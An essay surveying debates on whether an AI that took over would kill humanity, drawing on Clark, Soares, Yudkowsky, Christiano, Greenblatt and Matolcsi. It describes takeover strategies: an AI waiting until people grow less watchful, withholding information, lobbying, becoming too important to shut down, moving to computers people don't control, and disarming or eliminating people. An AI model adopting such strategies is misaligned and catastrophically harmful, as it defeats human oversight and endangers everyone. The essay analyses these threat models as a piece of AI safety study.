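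The long timespan is a stronger reason to worry about control failing than about the price of the drones. A family that spends 1% of its income on locks every year has still spent only 1% of its income after fifty years, and the same is true of the drones as long as the AI's income lasts as long as they do. The risk of failure does build up if it stays constant, and 10³⁶ years is long enough for almost any constant risk to end in failure. But the risk might fall as the AI's defenses improve. The commenter gave a reason to think that people would keep having new ideas, but didn't explain why the AI would stop getting better at noticing them.

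### What elimination would cost

Clark compares what an AI could gain by killing everyone with what people supply to it and what it would lose if it failed. Suppose again that the AI's plans are worth 100 to it and the human veto reduces that by 5. If the electricity, chips and repairs that people provide are worth 20 to it, killing everyone would leave it 15 worse off, even if doing so took no resources and was certain to work.

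Now suppose that robots have taken over most of this work, and what people supply is worth only 1. Success would then gain the AI 4. But a failed attempt is the surest way to make people use their veto, and could cost the AI the 95 it would otherwise expect. It would need a chance of success of about 96% just to break even. (These figures are illustrative too. Clark gives the formula and declines to put numbers in it.)

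Clark warns that this comparison applies only to a single moment. An AI could spend years making itself less dependent on people and making them less watchful, then attack once the comparison favored it. Even the patient AI in the earlier model might wait. Guarding people for ten years at a yearly risk of one in a million would add up to a risk of about 0.00001. If waiting let it cut the chance of a failed attempt from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, that would reduce its risk by 0.0005. So we couldn't conclude from a peaceful decade that an AI had decided to keep people alive.

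People's defences might improve in the meantime. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which, in one version, an AI wipes out humanity. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI's abilities grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and people who could develop those would presumably also be much better at detecting and stopping an engineered disease.

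That is a good reason to expect an attack to be harder than today, though it depends on people building defences before they know they need them. Karnofsky compares recognising the threat to spotting a coup. Plotters hide evidence of their plans, so the warning signs are likely to be few and confusing.

Killing everyone would also be much harder than killing nearly everyone. If an attack killed 99% of people, about 80 million would be left, and some of them might be aboard submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The AI would have to keep looking for survivors, perhaps for years, and would need much of the same surveillance it was trying to avoid. It might need that surveillance anyway, because other AIs could threaten it, as could its own copies if their goals drifted, and watching people as well might take few additional resources.

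### Labour and trade

For now, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running, because people operate the power stations and make the chips. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI systems will be able to keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this ability is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never arrive. They discuss how clumsy today's humanoid robots are and how much industry depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down.

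If Lee is right, an AI that understood its situation would have a strong reason to keep a large number of people alive and working. If Cotra is right, that reason could disappear in a few years. Clark also points out that the AI depends on humanity at large, not on its particular supervisors, so it could lose very little by removing a few thousand of them.

Even AI systems that could manage without people might gain by trading with them. An online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* gives the example of an AI that is better than people at everything and whose goal is to find prime numbers. It has a limited number of chips, and each can either search for primes or control a robot that maintains its servers. The AI may do better to keep its chips searching and have people maintain the servers in exchange for something it can easily produce, perhaps a vaccine.

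An AI could gain by employing people even if it were better than them at every task, just as a surgeon can gain by employing a slower typist. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Whether the AI would gain even more by killing people and taking what they use depends on which resources it is short of. People need few advanced chips to stay alive, so an AI short of chips would gain little by killing them. An AI short of land or electricity would have more to gain, because farms and cities occupy land it could use for solar panels.

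The AI might also replace people with better trading partners, such as machines that do the same work for less electricity. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had taken over much of their work. This didn't require any hostility toward horses. They could still pull carts, and at a low enough wage they would still have been worth using, but that wage no longer covered the cost of their feed.

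The comparison with horses is imperfect because horses never owned land or voted. A machine that is a better trading partner than people may also be a more dangerous opponent, so an AI worried about rivals might prefer to deal with people, whom it can easily defeat. But it could avoid that risk by building simple machines with no goals of their own. Gains from trade probably delay the point when eliminating people becomes worthwhile by years or perhaps decades, but they give a very patient AI little reason to keep people forever.

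An AI that kills people loses the chance to change its mind, while one that keeps them can still kill them later. If a patient AI thought people might turn out to be useful in some unforeseen way, for instance as a source of information about how minds evolve, it would have a reason to keep them. Suppose it expected them to be worth one ten-billionth of what it has each year, after subtracting the resources spent on guards. With a discount rate of 10⁻⁸ and no real danger from a revolt, this comes to a total of 0.01 of what it has, ten times the loss from elimination in the earlier model. The impatient AI would value the same benefit at only 0.000000002.

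### When human rulers kill instead of ruling

Human rulers have sometimes faced a version of this choice. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, treat mass killing as a decision that a group in power makes for gain. Their model predicts that mass killing is most likely in countries that are polarized, earn a lot from natural resources, face institutional limits on how rulers can share out that income, and have workers who produce little. They tested this on data about countries and ethnic groups and found that oil, gas and diamonds play the predicted role.

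For example, a government might earn 100 a year from oil and have to give a fifth of it to a minority whose work brings in 10 a year in taxes. If the government killed them, it would gain 20 and lose 10. If their work brought in 30 in taxes, it would lose money by killing them. If the government could keep all the oil income anyway, it would not need to kill anyone to get it, though it might still fear a rebellion.

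Much of this applies to a self-sufficient AI, which would get its wealth from sunlight and minerals and very little from people's work. If an agreement obliged it to give every living person a share, it would keep more of its wealth whenever someone died. Esteban and colleagues' model suggests that such an agreement might be safer if humanity's total share didn't depend on the number of people, though the AI would still gain if nobody was left to collect it.

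An AI differs from a human ruler in several ways, some of which would make it more dangerous to people and others less. A human ruler needs thousands of people to carry out a massacre, and some of them may refuse or talk. Other states might also punish him. An AI with its own robots would have neither problem, so in these respects people would be in more danger from it than from a human government.

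On the other hand, human rulers are no cleverer than the people they rule. Some governments turn to murder partly because a large, hostile population is hard to control, and an AI far more capable than people would find them easier to control. But a ruler who massacres one group usually keeps the others to work and pay taxes, while an AI that feared a rival in the distant future would have reason to kill everyone.

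The model explains when mass killing becomes more likely, not what rulers usually do. Nearly every government has opponents, and most don't massacre them, even in countries with oil. Some hold back out of decency and others because killing wouldn't benefit them, so we can't infer from Esteban and colleagues' results how an AI without any decency would behave in the same position.

### Disarming people without killing them

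Instead of guarding everyone forever or killing everyone, the AI could take away the few things that make people dangerous to it. It could dismantle nuclear weapons and take over the factories that make advanced chips. This might not take much policing. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and people without such chips would find it very hard to build a rival superintelligence.

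Disarming people isn't quite a single payment, because they would still remember how chips work and might rebuild the factories in secret. But the AI would then have to watch for large industrial projects and not for what every person on Earth was thinking. Suppose it cost the patient AI 0.0001 to disarm people, and the chance of a successful revolt was then one in a trillion per year. If the remaining guards cost a trillionth a year, as before, the total would be about 0.0003, which is still less than the 0.001 it would cost to kill everyone. (Disarming people could itself kill many of them, if the AI took away computers that hospitals and food suppliers relied on.)

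An AI might not need to disarm anyone openly. Clark compares its position to that of employees and companies, who have bosses and regulators who can stop them. Employees and companies almost never kill these people. Instead, they lobby them, withhold information from them, and try to become too important to shut down. Clark thinks an AI might do the same, which could leave people with a formal veto that they are never in a position to use. It might also move to computers and power supplies that people don't control, so that the veto no longer affected it. Neither method has to harm anyone directly, and people would be less likely to notice and retaliate than if the AI attacked them.

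Elimination would therefore be the easiest option only if the AI could kill eight billion people at little risk to itself but could not keep them disarmed or put itself out of their reach. A superintelligence with its own factories and robots is unlikely to be in that position, because whatever made killing easy would probably make the alternatives easy too. An AI at an earlier stage is more likely to be, since destroying things is often easier than guarding them. It might be able to design a deadly virus but have no police drones, and if it expected someone to finish building a rival AI within months, it might not have time to get any. But it would probably still need people to keep its power stations running.

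## What it would cost a secure AI to keep humans alive

Suppose the AI has already won. It has its own factories and robots, it doesn't need anyone's work, and nobody can threaten it. It no longer has a reason to kill people as opponents, but it might still kill them while doing something else, as a builder kills ants when he digs a foundation.

### Why indifference would be enough

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all life on Earth. One reason, which he also gave with Benson-Tilsen, is that living things contain usable matter and energy, and an AI can strip the Earth as well as the asteroids. He adds that the AI wouldn't have to touch anyone to kill them, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

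The world's forests hold very little energy compared with the Sun, but Soares thinks it would still be valuable for an AI to burn them if that let it launch its probes slightly sooner. The universe is expanding, and every year some galaxies pass out of reach of any spacecraft that hasn't yet left. By launching earlier, the AI would reach a few galaxies it would otherwise have missed.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) responds to the common objection that an AI would lose very little by leaving a gap in the collectors for us. He agrees that the loss would be small, but argues that this alone wouldn't lead the AI to leave the gap. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 out of $170 billion, which was roughly the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault won't send you $77 just because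 he can afford it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things that cost $77 each, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, and there are far more than two billion things he could buy.

If the AI wanted to keep people alive, it would need only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy to do so. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Feeding people takes much more sunlight than this because farms waste most of the light that falls on them.

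The outcome therefore depends on how much, if at all, the AI cares about people. Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring after reflection, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from speed. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill people as a by-product, and keeping the planet livable might delay it by about a month.

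A rough calculation (not Christiano's) gives a similar range. A spacecraft that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16 billion light-years away. Leaving a year later would shorten its reach by one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the reachable space would shrink by about three parts in 16 billion. A month's delay would shrink it by about one part in 60 billion.

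Christiano argues that if keeping people alive takes only a trillionth of an AI's resources, a very slight concern for them could be enough to save them. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people would collectively spend much more than that to preserve the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also thinks that preferences form in messy ways, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make us confident an AI would care nothing for the civilisation that built it.

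Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AI systems. A delay of two days would hardly matter to AI systems as a whole, but it could make one of them lose a war. A weak AI might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to make them harmless. And an AI might want something that leaves no room for us, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He considers each of these more likely than an AI killing everyone for resources because it doesn't care about them at all.

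Soares answered that he had written only about an AI that was truly indifferent. He and Christiano largely agree about what such an AI would do but disagree about how likely an AI is to be that indifferent.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how likely human deaths and extinction would be if misaligned AI systems took over. The estimates don't cover how likely a takeover is. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and his figures are guesses. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them against their will into what amounts to someone else, and he counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

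Greenblatt considers three causes of death and focuses mostly on industrial expansion. AI systems might keep building until the Earth was uninhabitable, perhaps until the oceans boiled. He thinks that saving people from this would delay the AI systems by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. They could build at full speed until they were able to make shelters for everyone, pause while they moved people in, and then resume building.

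Leaving the Earth itself intact would take longer, because more of the early building would have to happen in space. Greenblatt guesses the delay would be less than three years, and probably less than one. He thinks either option would use at most about a billionth of the AI systems' eventual resources.

He then works out how likely they are to pay that price.

1. There is perhaps an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it.
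2. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI systems might be so impatient that a month matters a great deal to them, or they might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. They might also never get round to it, since people and organisations are usually bad at acting on very minor priorities.
3. That leaves a chance of about 70% that a small motive exists and is enough (85% × 80% = 68%).
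4. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. This would overcome some of the problems in step 2, so he lowers the 20% to 15%.
5. The AI systems might not want to expand quickly at all, which improves people's chances a little more.

He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

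People could also die in the takeover itself. Killing them might make the takeover easier or the AI's power more secure afterwards, and failed attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt thinks the death toll could be anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. Some commenters thought his estimate was too low, because an AI would have less reason than a human ruler to keep people alive. He replied that coup leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed, and that he thinks the same is true for AI.

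The last remaining reason an AI might kill people is that it wants to harm them, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Training exposes AI systems to people a great deal, so they might develop strange preferences about us in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific goals.

| Cause of death | Expected harm | Chance of extinction |
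|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| An active wish to harm | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds about 26 percentage points, so he expects a takeover to kill about 50% of people overall.

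These totals depend heavily on the 85% in the first step, which Greenblatt says he didn't have time to explain in detail. He later guessed that there was only a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on them. If nobody else gave the AI systems a reason to spare people, and we keep the 15% from step 4, the chance that a motive exists and is enough falls from about 72% to 30%.

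Greenblatt's estimates have also changed several times. In a comment under Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut this to about 20%. After publishing his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. He doesn't think the exact figure matters much, because people should probably take much the same precautions whether a takeover would kill 25% of them or 90%.

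### A small fraction or a small amount

Christiano and Greenblatt both rely on the idea that an AI which cares slightly about people would give up a tiny fraction of its resources for them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that a tiny fraction of an enormous amount can still be enormous. For example, if an AI could reach a billion galaxies and lost one by saving people, it would give up only a billionth of what it could have, but that galaxy would contain about a hundred billion stars.

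Now suppose the AI values our survival as much as a million stars, though we need only one. It would still let us die if keeping us alive meant giving up the galaxy, which is worth 100,000 times as much to it. If its preferences are scope-sensitive, this holds however many galaxies it already has, because the billionth is worth as much to it as the first.

An AI willing to give up a fixed fraction of its resources to keep people alive would behave very differently. If that fraction were a millionth, it would be willing to give up as many as a thousand galaxies, and it would need to give up only one.

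We can write the difference as two utility functions. Let *r* be the AI's total resources and *k* the amount it loses by sparing people. If the AI's utility is *r*, plus a fixed bonus *h* if people survive, it will spare them only if *h* is greater than *k*. If its utility is the logarithm of *r*, plus a bonus *e* if people survive, it will spare them if *e* is greater than about *k*/*r*. In the example, *h* would have to be worth more than a galaxy, but *e* would only have to be more than about a billionth.

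The commenter compared the first kind of concern to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, unless she gets tired of them. She doesn't spend 1% of her fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt answered that he had meant the fractional kind of small motive, where the AI would give up a billionth of its resources even after it learned how much it could do with that billionth. He thinks this is a fairly natural way to care about others, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or exterminate aliens for their planet when they would lose so little by leaving them alone. He grants that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't hold back in this way, but he doubts that every advanced AI would be like that.

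Other commenters found this much less natural. One argued that people care in fractions because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that a superintelligence with the same flaw would be worse at many other things. Another estimated that if an AI turned the matter needed to keep one person minimally comfortable into an ideal computer, that computer could do as much in one second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years.

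Christiano's example of $100 a year doesn't settle this, because $100 is small both in absolute terms and as a fraction of what humanity produces, and nobody has ever had the chance to turn down a galaxy. Greenblatt's example of the aliens is more relevant, and many people probably would leave the aliens alone. But that may be because they think killing is wrong, not because they have set aside a billionth of their resources for aliens. An AI could also have a rule against killing, in which case the size of the galaxy wouldn't matter, but developers would have to give the AI that rule and make sure it had no loopholes.

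If an AI has scope-sensitive preferences and only a small, fixed concern for people, the small sacrifice needed to spare them gives them very little protection. Such an AI is also the most likely to hurry. An AI with satiable preferences would have less reason to boil the oceans.

An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not keep them alive if it also cared slightly about too many other things. If it gave a billionth of its resources to each, it could support at most a billion, and it might leave humans out in favor of other things it had learned to like.

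### Deals with others and worries about simulation

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it expected someone else to reward it. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept its makers alive, or it might suspect that it was being tested in a simulation. Matolcsi (2024) proposes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that if humanity builds safe AI, it should run many simulations of worlds like ours and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that takes over and leaves people alone. A young AI that took over our world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth would lose it one planet if its world was real and gain it ten if its world was simulated, so it should spare Earth if it thinks the chance of a simulation is above one in eleven.

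Such a deal would work even on an AI that only wanted as many paperclips as possible, as long as the reward was big enough. But if sparing people delayed the AI so that it lost a whole galaxy, ten planets wouldn't make up for the loss, and the people running the simulations would have to offer galaxies. Soares doubts that humanity has much chance of being able to make such offers, and thinks that people who could make them might prefer to spend their resources on something else. The AI might also be able to collect a reward from aliens if it scanned people's brains, killed everyone and sold the scans. These doubts matter for Greenblatt's totals, because he said that about 60% of his confidence that AI systems would have a small motive to spare people came from such deals.

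### What a slight concern might preserve

An AI could care slightly about something that resembles human life without caring about the people alive now. Soares thinks this is moderately likely, and he counts that outcome as killing us. He compares it to people who want to preserve the natural environment but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. They might change a forest so much that little of the original was left.

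A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI that acts on its minor preferences will also act on the ones that are bad for us. It might slightly prefer an Earth with a bigger economy, a healthier ecosystem or more law-abiding inhabitants, and the best way to get any of these might not involve humans. An AI that began as a personal assistant might want plenty of rewarding assistant work, so it could fill the Earth with creatures that constantly needed help planning their holidays, and it might find them more satisfying than people. Another commenter suggested that the AI might settle for an imitation that took fewer resources, as a child who can't have a dog might accept a plush one.

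Greenblatt answers that an AI might care about what existing people want, not just about having something like people around. Such an AI wouldn't replace us with better-behaved copies, because we would object. He thinks AI systems could well pick up a weak form of this concern by default, since people have some of it. A critic replied that people are only one example, and that if we had good reason to expect such concern from an AI, we would already have solved about 90% of the alignment problem.

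Human respect for others also has limits. In the same discussion, a commenter imagines a planet whose inhabitants sincerely want to build a machine that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children, and would be furious if anyone tried to stop them. The commenter expects that many people would demand a violent intervention anyway. An AI might feel the same way about some of the things we want for our own children.

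The AI might also scan people's brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Some people would be delighted, but others, including many religious people, might prefer to die. Greenblatt counts being scanned as death only if the person would still object after thinking it over, but an AI that cared slightly about people might scan them without waiting to learn whether they would.

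Today's language models often sound as if they care about people, and one commenter asked Soares why that wasn't evidence against his view. Soares replied that a model can sound caring without caring, and that even if it did care about something, he would expect that to be only loosely related to human welfare. A superintelligence that pursued it to the limit, he said, could produce a world far from what is good for people. The commenter thought that models' good understanding of human language should make it easier to train them to care about the right thing. That seems a fair reason for some hope, but it depends on developers doing that training well, and Christiano and Greenblatt were asking what would happen if they had failed.

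### Survival without the stars

An AI that took over could spare everyone and let humanity keep the Sun for good. Greenblatt thinks giving people a whole star would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources within the AI's reach. People could survive and live well on that, though they might not fully govern themselves. Even under Matolcsi's proposal, the AI would stop them from building a rival and step in if they were about to destroy themselves.

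People's hopes for the wider universe would mostly go unfulfilled. The AI in these arguments leaves people alone because they use so few resources, and it might refuse if they wanted more. In the example with a billion galaxies, 1% of the universe would be ten million galaxies, and an AI willing to give up only a millionth of its resources would not give up that many.

Matolcsi wants to save Earth because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, but he admits his plan is a bad deal for anyone who thinks twice the resources can create twice the value. For them, he writes, keeping only the Earth would still be a huge tragedy. Christiano likewise says he cares a lot about whether humanity builds an excellent and flourishing civilisation, not just about whether people die.
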